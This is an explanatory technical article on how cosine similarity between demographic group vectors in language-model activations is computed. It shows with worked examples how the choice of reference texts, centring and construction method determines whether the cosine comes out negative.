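# Cosine similarity between demographic group vectors in language models, and when a negative value is informative

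## Activations, directions and cosine similarity

Researchers use cosine similarity between demographic group vectors to compare how a language model represents different groups of people. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that predicts text by computing long lists of numbers. A researcher can run the model on texts about one group, or texts written as if by its members, and average the resulting lists. Subtracting the average for a set of reference texts gives a vector for that group. The cosine of the angle between two groups' vectors runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). A negative value means that the vectors, measured from that reference, are more than a right angle apart, which does not imply that the two groups of people are opposed to each other.

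### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a second table converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

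Each token keeps a running vector on its way up the stack. A layer reads this vector, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what the layer computed

This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers draw on earlier tokens, the vector for "bank" after "river" soon differs from the vector for "bank" after "savings", and the vector at the last token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. An activation is the list of numbers at one token and one layer, usually more than a thousand numbers long. A text of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 1,600 activations, so comparing two texts requires first choosing a layer and a token position.

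It also matters where in the model the vectors are read. Each layer computes additional vectors called queries and keys, which in the standard design affect the output only through the products of queries with keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that stretching the queries along some coordinates and shrinking the keys to compensate changes the angles among the keys but not the model's outputs. A cosine between keys therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. This rescaling doesn't change the residual stream, so it is safer to measure angles there.

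### Concepts as directions

The usual reason to expect an angle between activations to mean something is the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, states it as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Its example is a "truth direction" that Marks and Tegmark identified in 2023. They found that a simple linear classifier could separate true from false statements across quite different topics.

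It remains a hypothesis, and people mean several things by it. Yao and colleagues separate the versions. On one reading a concept is an offset, so that changing a text in a given respect adds roughly the same vector whatever else the text contains. On another it is a readout: some weighted sum of the numbers in an activation tells you whether the concept is present. There is also an additive version, in which an activation is a sum of many concept directions, each with its own strength. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe a common form of it, where only a few directions are active at once and the directions are almost perpendicular to each other. (They also argue that some features are curved shapes, which a single direction cannot capture.)

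Group vectors are a kind of offset. None of the three versions of the hypothesis is stated in terms of angles. Yao and colleagues observe that using a cosine as evidence adds an assumption about how to measure similarity, which is not part of the hypothesis.

### Dot product, projection and cosine

The mathematics needs only two dimensions. For vectors u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂):

- The dot product is u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.
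- The length of u is ‖u‖ = √(u·u).
- The projection of u onto v is u·v / ‖v‖, the distance that u reaches along the line of v, with a minus sign if it reaches backwards.
- The cosine is cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

With thousands of coordinates the sums get longer and nothing else changes. Here is u = (4, 3), which has length 5, against three other vectors of length 5:

| v | Dot product | Projection of u onto v | Cosine | Angle |
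|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 24 | 4.8 | 0.96 | 16° |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| (0, −5) | −15 | −3 | −0.6 | 127° |

In the top row, a step along u moves almost the same distance along v. In the middle row, it doesn't change the position along v, and in the bottom row, it moves backwards along v by part of the step's length.

Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. Replacing (3, 4) with (30, 40) leaves the value at 0.96. A group vector that barely differs from zero can therefore have the same cosine as a long one, and a reader can't tell the two apart from the cosine alone.

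The sign of the cosine also depends on the origin the vectors are measured from. Berlin and Warsaw lie in nearly the same direction from Lisbon, but in opposite directions from Poznań, which is between them. Similarly, the points (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a cosine of 0.96 when measured from (0, 0). Measured from (3, 3), they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Measured from (3.5, 3.5), they become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1.

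Subtracting a mean from activations changes the origin from which they are measured. There is a good reason to do this. Adding the same constant vector to every activation changes the cosines between raw activations, but not the cosines taken after subtracting the mean. The subtraction still replaces an arbitrary origin with a chosen one, so the resulting cosines depend on that choice.

A cosine also does not measure how well a model keeps two concepts apart, because a dot product can separate vectors that overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses the example of "cat" and "happy". If the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6, but each concept can still be read out perfectly. The dot product with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the dot product with (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy".

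### From word embeddings to whole texts

The practice of representing a social category by subtracting one word's vector from another's comes from word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear around it. The differences between these vectors follow regular patterns. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that in an embedding learned from Google News articles, "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They took ten word pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, and found that a single direction, which they treated as the gender direction, accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. When they projected occupations onto the she–he difference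 alone, the positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

The sign of a projection can depend on whether an average is subtracted first. In the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues, "male" and "female" both had positive projections on the gender direction, which put both on its female side, with "female" further out. The two words fell on opposite sides of zero only after the researchers subtracted the average of their vectors.

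Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) then compared whole categories with each other in *The Geometry of Culture*. They built axes for gender, class and race by averaging differences such as man–woman, rich–poor and black–white. They tested the axes against a survey in which 398 people in the United States rated 59 items, including steak, opera and plumber, on matching scales. In the Google News embedding, the correlations with the survey ratings were 0.88 for gender, 0.70 for race and 0.52 for class. In an embedding built from scanned books, the race correlation was only 0.17, which is one reason their historical analysis covers only gender and class.

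That analysis used the cosine between the axes themselves. Its rule was that unrelated axes are about 90 degrees apart, so a clear departure from 90 degrees suggests a meaningful relationship. The rule works because two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d in size, which is 0.06 for 300 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,000. In American books from the early twentieth century, femininity was associated with higher class. By the last decades of the century, the gender and class axes were close to perpendicular.

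A negative value can simply reflect the order in which a pair of opposites is listed. In American text from 1890 to 1910, the axis closest to class among 442 pairs of opposites was weak–strong, with a cosine similarity of −0.292. Reversing the pair to strong–weak changes the value to +0.292.

Rozado (2019), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, extended the approach to seven embeddings and to age, religion, sexual orientation and politics, among other categories. The study computes the cosine between each demographic axis and 3,872 axes made from dictionary opposites, such as maternal–paternal, but not between demographic axes. Rozado also tested whether the choice of words mattered by randomly dropping some of the words that defined an axis. Dropping a quarter of them hardly changed the axis's associations with positive and negative terms, and dropping three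 quarters often weakened those associations but rarely reversed them.

Large language models have since replaced word embeddings in this work. A word embedding gives "nurse" the same vector in every sentence, so it is poorly suited to comparing whole texts, or answers to the same question in the voices of two different people. The idea of a direction carried over to the newer models. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits Bolukbasi's group with the hypothesis that a linear subspace holds all the information about a concept, and lists later tests of it on grammatical gender and verb number (singular or plural).

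The modern work most similar to the cultural axes is *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025). It uses 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, built from the embedding matrices of current models, again with one fixed vector per token. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05 and many others fell between 0.1 and 0.3. These cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between people's ratings on the same scales. Moving a word's vector along one axis also shifted the model's answers about that word on the other axes, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. The cosine between two directions can therefore be informative, at least for axes between named opposites.

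Comparisons of demographic groups now mostly start from activations over whole texts. The usual method is difference in means, which subtracts one average activation from another. Yao and colleagues class the result as the same kind of object as the old word offsets. But a group vector has a name at only one end, unlike an axis such as rich–poor, whose negative side has a plain meaning because both ends are named. The other end of a group vector is whatever the researcher chose to subtract.

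Suppose a researcher builds vectors for two groups in a space of 4,000 dimensions and finds a cosine of −0.4, which is an angle of about 114 degrees. The value is about 25 times the typical size for random directions, and larger in magnitude than anything that class showed against those 442 pairs of opposites. But the two vectors are not random directions, and the same two averages could have given a positive value from a different starting point, so it is unclear what the negative value tells the researcher about the groups.

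## How a group vector is computed

A group vector takes one line of arithmetic to compute, so most possible mistakes are in which texts the researcher chooses and where they read the activations.

### From texts to a subtraction

For example, the two groups might be pensioners and students. The researcher writes a sentence with a gap, "The … asked the bank for a small loan", and fills the gap once with "pensioner" and once with "student". The two resulting texts are a matched pair, meaning they differ only in the group cue. A vector computed from a single pair would depend heavily on that one sentence, so the researcher writes a few hundred sentences of this kind, about shopping, travel, illness and other topics.

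Next, the researcher runs the model on every sentence and keeps one activation from each, always from the same layer and token position. It is best to count the position from the end, because a tokenizer may split "pensioner" into two tokens and leave "student" whole, which would shift every later token by one place. Most studies use the final token, as *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) does for its gender vectors. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) instead averages over all the tokens of the model's reply.

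The final token affects what the vector contains. Cyberey and colleagues put a question before each sentence and the beginning of an answer after it, such as "The gender mentioned is". The activation is therefore read just before the model names a gender, so the vector probably contains a good deal of information about the next word, "female" or "male". A vector read at the full stop of a plain sentence may not contain as much of this information.

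Researchers also have to choose which layer the vector comes from. They often want a vector for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, to see how the output changes. They usually try every layer and keep the one that works best. Cyberey and colleagues score each layer, except the 5% closest to the output, by how well projections onto its vector sort held-out texts into female and male. This is sensible for steering but awkward for comparing groups, because separate searches can end at different layers. For a comparison, it is safer to fix one layer for all the groups before looking at any cosines.

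What remains is the difference in means itself: average the pensioner activations, average the student activations, which serve as the reference here, and subtract.

### Paired and unpaired data

Write a₁, …, aₙ for the activations on the pensioner texts and b₁, …, bₘ for those on the student texts. For two unpaired sets, the group vector is

g = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + bₘ)/m

If the texts come in n matched pairs, the researcher can subtract within each pair and then average the differences:

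g = [(a₁ − b₁) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)]/n

Regrouping the terms turns the paired formula into the unpaired one with m = n. As long as every pair counts equally, the two give the same vector. Here is a case with three frames and two coordinates:

| Frame | Pensioner | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | (5, 2) | (4, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Train | (7, 3) | (5, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Doctor | (3, 4) | (3, 1) | (0, 3) |
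| Average | (5, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |

The average of the differences is (1, 2), and so is the difference of the averages.

The paired and unpaired formulas give different results when pairs are incomplete or weighted unequally. If the student text about the doctor is missing, the unpaired formula gives (0.5, 2), because it still includes the pensioner text about the doctor. The paired formula drops the doctor frame and gives (1.5, 1.5). Rescaling each difference to length one before averaging, so that no single pair dominates, also makes the results differ.

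The benefit of pairing comes from how the texts are written, not from the formula. Writing them in pairs guarantees that both averages contain the same frames.

### What matching removes and what it leaves in

Suppose an activation is roughly the sum of a part due to the frame, a part due to the group cue, and a part due to the particular combination of the two. Both members of a pair have the same frame, so subtracting one activation from the other removes the frame's part. Averaging these differences across pairs gives a vector that contains the average effect of the cue plus the average of the combination parts.

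Those combination parts are a reason to vary the frames. "The pensioner applied for her first job" is slightly odd because of how the frame and the cue combine. If most frames concern banks, the result is a vector for pensioners at banks, and matching does not correct this.

Matching also doesn't control for other differences between the cues. "Pensioner" and "student" differ in age, but also in income, daily activities, and how often the words appear in text. Using "75-year-old" and "20-year-old" instead removes some of these differences but introduces digits. Using several wordings for each group reduces the influence of any one wording's peculiarities.

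A group vector built from names would pick up more unrelated information than one built from nouns. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses lists of 50 first names for each combination of race and gender in a simulated college admissions task. The lists for white applicants include Hunter and Ginger, and those for black applicants include Queen and Precious, all of which are also ordinary English words. The lists for Asian applicants mix Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese, Chinese and Indian names, and some entries, such as Chen Wei, are two words long, while nearly all names in the other lists are one word. The task uses these names as inputs and not to build vectors, but a vector built from them would reflect their other meanings, national origins and lengths along with race.

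Texts that group members wrote themselves are even harder to use. Two people seldom write the same sentence, so there are no matched pairs to subtract, and the groups' texts may differ in topic and length. Translating a text from one dialect into another keeps the topic fixed, but the two versions still differ in spelling and vocabulary, and only one of them is an original.

A researcher can also randomise everything except the attribute of interest, instead of matching texts. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) has Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, play a dictator game, in which the player decides how much money to give to a stranger. Each prompt assigns the model a gender and an age from 20 to 60. The prompts also vary whether the player may take money as well as give it, and whether the two will meet afterwards. The age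 vector is the average activation at age 40 minus the average at age 20. Differences in the other attributes should average out over many trials.

How well other attributes even out depends on the number of trials per group. With 1,000 trials and 41 possible ages, each age comes up about 24 times. The shares of women in two random sets of 24 typically differ by around 14 percentage points, so the age vector would include roughly 14% of the gender vector by chance, which matched prompts would reduce to zero.

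Ma deals with overlap in a further step. To isolate an attribute with vector v from another with vector w, the method subtracts the part of v that lies along w:

v′ = v − (v·w / ‖w‖²) w

Replacing v with v′, its component orthogonal to w, removes both accidental and real overlap, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The cosine between v′ and w is zero whatever the data were, so the cosine has to be computed before this step to show how the two group vectors relate.

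### Four kinds of identity vector

Researchers may use the term "identity vector" for a person mentioned in the text, for the user the model infers, for a persona the model adopts, or for a stereotype. These require different prompts:

| Kind | Example prompt | What the subtraction contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned person | "My neighbour is a pensioner. What should I give her for her birthday?" | Texts about a pensioner and texts about a student |
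| Inferred user | "I stopped work twelve years ago and my grandson set up this computer. How do I print a letter?" | Messages that seem to come from a pensioner and messages that seem to come from a student |
| Adopted persona | "You are a 75-year-old pensioner. Should the town close its library?" | The model answering as a pensioner and the model answering as a student |
| Stereotype | "A pensioner and a student were in the phone shop. Who needed help with the app?" | The answer "the pensioner" and the answer "the student" |

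A stereotype vector contrasts texts whose answer fits the stereotype with texts whose answer does not, whereas the other vectors contrast two groups. Both of the stereotype vector's averages come from texts that mention a pensioner and a student.

A positive cosine between this stereotype vector and the vector for a mentioned pensioner could be due to the word "pensioner" alone, since in the phone shop example the stereotyped answer contains that word and the other answer contains "student". If the question had been "Who set up the app in a minute?", the stereotyped answer would have been "the student", and the wording would have lowered the cosine instead. Using a set of questions balanced between the two directions mostly removes the problem, but a reader can't tell from the cosine whether the set was balanced.

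The other three kinds do contrast groups, but they are not interchangeable. Telling a model that a neighbour is a pensioner gives it a fact about someone, while telling it to be a pensioner changes how it should write. A low cosine between the two resulting vectors could mean that the model handles the fact and the role differently, or it could arise because the cue comes twelve tokens before the end in one set and forty in the other. A high cosine might come from a shared idea of old age, or just from the word "pensioner" appearing in both sets.

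The kinds also overlap. "My neighbour is a pensioner" is weak evidence about the user, but "My wife is a pensioner" is a strong hint about the user's age. I doubt that many sets of natural prompts contain only one kind.

### The vectors in the sensitivity audit

The 2026 audit by Cyberey and colleagues shows how these choices combine. It tests whether models rely on gender or race when they judge defendants, loan applicants, college applicants and patients. The researchers steer each model along a gender or race vector and record how its decisions change.

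The gender vector comes from third-person descriptions that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits. The race vector comes from first-person text in two dialects, African American Language and White Mainstream English. One source consists of tweets in African American Language with human translations into White Mainstream English. The other consists of instructions in White Mainstream English with machine translations into African American Language. Using both sources means that neither dialect is always the translated one.

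In the terms of the table above, the gender vector concerns a mentioned person, and the race vector concerns the writer, who is close to the inferred user. A cosine between them would reflect the difference between gender and race, but also the differences between descriptions and first-person speech and between ChatGPT's prose and tweets. Any of these differences could produce a negative value. The audit doesn't need this cosine because it steers with one vector at a time.

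Both vectors also depart from the plain difference in means. They use a weighted method from the 2025 paper by Cyberey and colleagues, which sorts texts by the model's own guesses instead of by human labels. For gender it works like this:

1. For each text x, compute a score s(x), the probability that the next word is a female term such as "she" or "woman", minus the probability that it is a male term.
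2. Put texts with a score above 0.05 in the female set, those below −0.05 in the male set, and the rest in a neutral set.
3. Subtract the neutral set's average activation from every activation.
4. Average each gendered set, giving texts with stronger scores more weight.
5. Rescale both averages to length one and subtract the male one from the female one.

The neutral texts affect the result whenever the two averages differ in length, because the rescaling then prevents the neutral average from cancelling in the final subtraction.

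The 2025 paper tests the weighted method on eight models by correlating projections onto the vector with the scores. On Llama 3.1-8B the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the plain difference in means. On Qwen-7B it was 0.88 compared with 0.69, and on two other models the methods tied. The test somewhat favours the weighted method, because the same kind of scores are used to set the weights and to judge the result. It also doesn't show how far apart the two methods' directions are.

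Sorting texts by the model's predictions changes what a group vector represents. Cyberey and colleagues report that the model associated many dialect sentences with a different group from the one in the dataset. Such a sentence counts towards the group the model predicted, or towards the neutral set. If its translation is placed in the same set, which may happen, the pair provides no contrast. The resulting vector represents speech that the model classifies as black or white. This is suitable for auditing the model, but it is a poor substitute for the average over texts that members of a group wrote.

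The audit also rebuilds its vectors from a second dataset, in which people wrote once as themselves and once in the voice of another racial identity. The cosines between the old and new vectors were:

| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Fin-Llama3 (finance) | 0.96 | not tested |
| Saul-7B (law) | not tested | 0.58 |

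The value for Saul-7B compares vectors from two different layers, so it can't be set against the others.

The two vectors in the gender column nearly coincide, which is a little surprising because one comes from third-person descriptions and the other from texts in people's own voices. The prompt is a likely reason. If the audit kept the 2025 paper's wording, both vectors are taken just before the model names a gender, when its internal state is much the same whatever text came before. The race vectors agree less, although both come from texts in people's own voices. One relies on dialect and the other on a self-portrayed identity, and in Ministral-8B these different cues give directions 47 degrees apart.

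### Probes and principal components

A logistic probe is a classifier that learns one weight per coordinate so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Together, the weights form a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this direction, which depends on how all the individual activations scatter, with the difference in means, which depends only on the two groups' averages.

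Scatter within the groups can make the best classifier's direction differ from the difference in means. Suppose the group means differ by 2 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second, so the difference in means is (2, 1), and the activations within each group have variances of 4 and 1 on those coordinates. If the activations in each group are normally distributed and the coordinates vary independently, the best classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 1) and puts less weight on the noisier first coordinate. The cosine between this direction and the difference in means is 0.80, though both come from the same data.

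The probe's direction is good for guessing the group from a new activation. The difference in means is the better choice for a group vector, which is defined by how far apart the averages are.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which a set of points spreads the most. Bolukbasi and colleagues used it on their ten word pairs. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a software framework for steering that offers two versions for matched pairs. One applies PCA to each activation minus the midpoint of its pair, and the other applies it to the difference within each pair.

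The differences between paired activations carry nearly the same information as the activations measured from each pair's midpoint, since each activation lies half a difference from that midpoint. But standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs. The activations measured from their midpoints already average to zero, so this step doesn't change them. The differences average to the difference in means, so the same step removes the vector the researcher wanted. The analysis then returns the direction in which the differences vary most from pair to pair.

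A principal component also has no inherent sign, because it defines a line but not which direction along it is positive. *EasySteer* projects both sets of texts onto the component and flips it if the positive set has the lower average. Without a rule like this, the sign of the cosine between two groups' components is arbitrary.

### How closely the methods agree

Herbster and colleagues compared the difference in means with logistic regression for two traits, compassion and honesty, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion. The cosine between the two methods' vectors, averaged over layers, was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen for compassion, and 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen for honesty. They attributed the 0.80 to greater overlap between Qwen's honest and dishonest activations, which shifted the classifier's direction away from the line between the averages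 to reduce errors.

These are traits, not demographic groups, and the contrast was stark because the prompts explicitly told the model to be honest or to deflect. Groups that differ more subtly would probably overlap more, so the 0.80 would be a better guide than the 0.99.

The first principal component can differ much more from the difference in means. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines between the two from −0.54 to 0.32. The −0.54 was for two sentiment vectors in Llama that had nearly the same effect on the model's behaviour. The paper concludes that behaviour does not determine a unique direction. That seems right, although two vectors with weak effects would also appear to affect behaviour in the same way.

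Changing the texts can affect a group vector as much as changing the method. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds two vectors for the same purpose in the same setting, both using difference in means but with different constructions. Their cosine similarity was 0.80 in the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, 0.26 in the 4-billion version, and −0.01 in a Qwen model, which is about what two random directions would give.

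Group directions in word embeddings, which predate these models, also depended on the words used to compute them. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the direction between "he" and "she" with gender directions built from other word sets. The cosine was 0.80 with a direction built from first names and 0.76 with one built from gendered word pairs. For nationality and religion, the paper compared the leading component of a full word list with that of eight words drawn from the list. The cosine was 0.56 for nationality and 0.72 for religion. The choice of words matters more for nationality because nationalities don't have obvious pairs of opposites, as gender does.

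It is possible to work out what such disagreement does to a cosine between groups. Let c be the cosine between the vectors of two groups, and suppose another method replaces one of the vectors with a version that has cosine r with the original. The new cosine between the groups must lie between

cr − √(1 − c²) √(1 − r²) and cr + √(1 − c²) √(1 − r²)

If the change of method has nothing to do with the other group's vector, the new value is simply cr. For c = −0.4, this gives:

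| Agreement r | Lowest possible | If the change is unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.53 | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| 0.94 | −0.69 | −0.38 | −0.06 |
| 0.80 | −0.87 | −0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | −0.93 | −0.28 | 0.37 |

If the agreement is above about 0.92, a cosine of −0.4 stays negative whatever the change was. The sign can flip at 0.80 or 0.70, where the race vectors in the audit and the harder cases elsewhere tend to fall. In thousands of dimensions, a change is usually unrelated and only brings the cosine closer to zero. Changes that move one group's vector towards or away from the other's are the dangerous ones, and a change that affects both groups at once, such as a new reference, can easily do that.

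## How the choice of comparison group sets the sign

The sign of the cosine between two group vectors depends on where the reference lies relative to the two group means. Write a and b for the two group means, r for the mean of the reference texts, and m for the midpoint between a and b. The group vectors are a − r and b − r, and multiplying out their dot product gives

(a − r)·(b − r) = ‖r − m‖² − ‖a − m‖²

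The cosine has the same sign as this difference, so it is negative when the reference is closer to the midpoint than the two group means are. Geometrically, the cosine is negative when the reference is inside the sphere centred on the midpoint and passing through both group means, zero when it is on the surface, and positive when it is outside.

Neutral texts, such as sentences about the weather, probably lie well outside this sphere, because they mention no group and so differ from the texts about both groups in the same way. The average of all the groups often falls inside the sphere, because it lies among the group means.

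If the reference is a third group, the three group means form a triangle, and the angle between the two group vectors is the triangle's angle at the reference. A triangle has at most one angle above 90 degrees, so at most one of the three possible reference groups can produce a negative cosine. For example, if the pensioner and student vectors have a cosine of −0.3 with nurses as the reference, then the cosine between students and nurses must be positive with pensioners as the reference, and the cosine between pensioners and nurses must be positive with students as the reference.

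### Baselines for unrelated groups

To judge a cosine, a researcher needs to know its baseline, which is the value that unrelated groups would give under the same construction. Suppose each group mean is a common point p plus a deviation of its own:

a = p + u_A, b = p + u_B, c = p + u_C

Suppose also that the deviations all have length d and are perpendicular to each other. This is a reasonable model of unrelated groups because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

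The point p cancels whenever one group mean is subtracted from another. For A − C and B − C, the dot product is

(u_A − u_C)·(u_B − u_C) = u_A·u_B − u_A·u_C − u_C·u_B + u_C·u_C = d²

Only the last term is nonzero, because all the other products are between perpendicular vectors. Each of the two group vectors has squared length 2d², so the cosine is d²/(2d²) = +1/2. It is positive only because the same C is subtracted in both vectors.

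For A − B and B − C, the only nonzero term in the dot product is −u_B·u_B, because B has a minus sign in one vector and a plus sign in the other, so the cosine is −1/2. For A − B and C − D, where all four groups are different, every term is zero, so the cosine is 0. For A − B and B − A, the cosine is −1 without any assumption about the groups, because the vectors differ only in sign.

Now let the reference be the average of all k group means, and subtract it from each mean to get the centred vectors. Any two of these have dot product −d²/k, and each has squared length d²(1 − 1/k). Their cosine similarity is therefore −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three groups and −0.11 for ten.

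These baselines show how little a bare cosine of −0.4 tells a reader:

| Vectors compared | Baseline | A cosine of −0.4 is |
|---|---|---|
| A − B and B − A | −1 | impossible |
| A − C and B − C | +0.5 | 0.9 below the baseline |
| A − B and C − D | 0 | 0.4 below |
| A − B and B − C | −0.5 | 0.1 above |
| A and B, each minus the average of 3 groups | −0.5 | 0.1 above |
| A and B, each minus the average of 10 groups | −0.11 | 0.29 below |

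A cosine similarity of −0.4 between the vectors for pensioners and students would be striking if both were measured relative to nurses. If we instead subtracted the average of three groups, the same value would mean that the two vectors are slightly closer together than those of unrelated groups.

The baseline also depends on the deviations having equal lengths. If the reference group's deviation has length e instead of d, the baseline for A − C and B − C becomes e²/(d² + e²). This is +0.2 when the reference group is half as far from p as the other groups. It is +0.8 when the reference group is twice as far, so an unusual reference group makes all the other groups look alike.

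Some researchers compare each group with the average of the remaining groups. This one-versus-rest construction looks different from subtracting the average of all the groups, but it gives the same directions. Writing g for the average of all k group means,

a − (average of the other groups) = k/(k − 1) × (a − g)

Subtracting the average of the other groups, instead of the average of all groups, makes each vector longer (by 50% for three groups) but doesn't change its direction, so the baseline is again −1/(k − 1). The directions match only if both averages weight every group equally or both weight every text equally.

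### A worked example with three groups

A small example with four coordinates shows several references at work on the same data. Let the neutral texts average to (0, 0, 0, 0). All three groups share a component s = (2, 0, 0, 0), which might represent the mention of any kind of person, and each group has its own deviation of length 1:

- Pensioners: (2, 1, 0, 0)
- Students: (2, 0, 1, 0)
- Nurses: (2, 0, 0, 1)

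When measured from the neutral mean, the vectors for pensioners and students have a dot product of 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5 = +0.8. The other two pairs have the same cosine.

The average of the three groups is (2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Relative to this average, pensioners are at (0, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and students at (0, −1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The dot product is −1/3 and both squared lengths are 2/3, so the cosine is −0.5, again for every pair. Subtracting the average removed the shared component and changed the cosine from +0.8 to −0.5, although the activations stayed the same.

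Pensioners and students might instead deviate in opposite ways, for instance along a coordinate related to age. If the students' vector moves to (2, −1, 0, 0) and the others stay where they are, the dot product measured from the neutral mean is 4 − 1 = 3 and the cosine is +0.6. The cosine is positive even though the two deviations are exact opposites, because the shared component is twice as long as either deviation.

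| Reference | Pensioners and students, unrelated deviations | Pensioners and students, opposite deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Nurses | +0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the three groups | −0.5 | −0.8 |

In every row, the cosine is lower for opposite deviations than for unrelated ones. But a reader who saw only the +0.6 from one study and the −0.5 from another would probably misinterpret both, because the +0.6 comes from opposite deviations and the −0.5 from unrelated ones.

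The neutral reference could not have given a negative cosine here under any arrangement of the deviations. If the shared component has length s and the two unit-length deviations have cosine ρ with each other, the cosine measured from the neutral mean is

(s² + ρ)/(s² + 1)

With s = 2, the cosine runs from 0.6 for opposite deviations to 1 for identical ones. It can be negative only if s is less than 1, and s depends on the choice of neutral texts. Sentences about an unspecified person would contain much of what the group texts have in common, so using them as the neutral texts would shorten the shared component. If s fell to 0.5, unrelated deviations would give a cosine of +0.2 and opposite ones −0.6. Two researchers could therefore report different signs for the same two groups because one used sentences about the weather and the other used sentences about "a person".

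### Why the average of the groups forces negative values

The derivation of −1/(k − 1) above assumed unrelated groups, but the result holds much more widely. Write v₁, …, v_k for the group means after subtracting their average. These centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplying it out gives

0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_k‖² = (sum of all squared lengths) + (sum of v_i·v_j over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j)

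The squared lengths are positive, so the dot products must add up to a negative number that cancels them. If every vector has the same length L, the squared lengths add up to kL², and each dot product is L² times a cosine. The cosines over all k(k − 1) ordered pairs therefore sum to −k, and their average is

−k / (k(k − 1)) = −1/(k − 1)

The proof does not depend on any property of language models or on how the groups relate to each other, so it would apply equally well to the average shopping baskets of k towns.

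This average has misled researchers because, in a language model, a value near −1/(k − 1) can look like evidence of a simplex, an arrangement in which vectors spread out at equal angles and every pair of centred vectors has that cosine. The average activations for different classes form a simplex in image classifiers trained for a long time. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves the identity in the form given here, calls it an accounting identity, and withdraws claims from an earlier version that relied on the average cosine. Abrahao suspects that similar interpretations elsewhere have the same problem.

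The constraint is especially tight for three groups. The three centred vectors sum to zero, so they form a triangle when laid head to tail, and the lengths of its sides determine its angles. If the lengths are equal, the triangle is equilateral and every cosine between the vectors is exactly −0.5, whatever the data. If the lengths differ, at least two of the three cosines are still negative, because a triangle has at least two angles below 90 degrees. The average of the three cosines always lies between −0.5 and −0.33.

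In the example with opposite deviations, the centred vectors for pensioners, students and nurses have lengths of 1.05, 1.05 and 0.67. These lengths determine the cosines, which are −0.8 between pensioners and students and −0.32 between nurses and each of the others. The cosines therefore contain only information that is already in the lengths. When a study reports negative cosines among three centred groups without giving their lengths, the negative values mostly reflect the arithmetic of centring.

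With four groups, the cosines gain some freedom. There are six pairs, and for vectors of equal length the six cosines must sum to −2. The constraint goes further than that, because the sum of any two of the vectors is minus the sum of the other two. Both sums have the same length, so the pair that makes up one sum must have the same cosine as the pair that makes up the other. If farmers join the example, the cosine between pensioners and students has to equal the one between nurses and farmers. That leaves three distinct values, which must sum to −1:

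| Arrangement | Pensioners–students and nurses–farmers | Pensioners–nurses and students–farmers | Pensioners–farmers and students–nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Two opposite pairs, at right angles to each other | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two clusters | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

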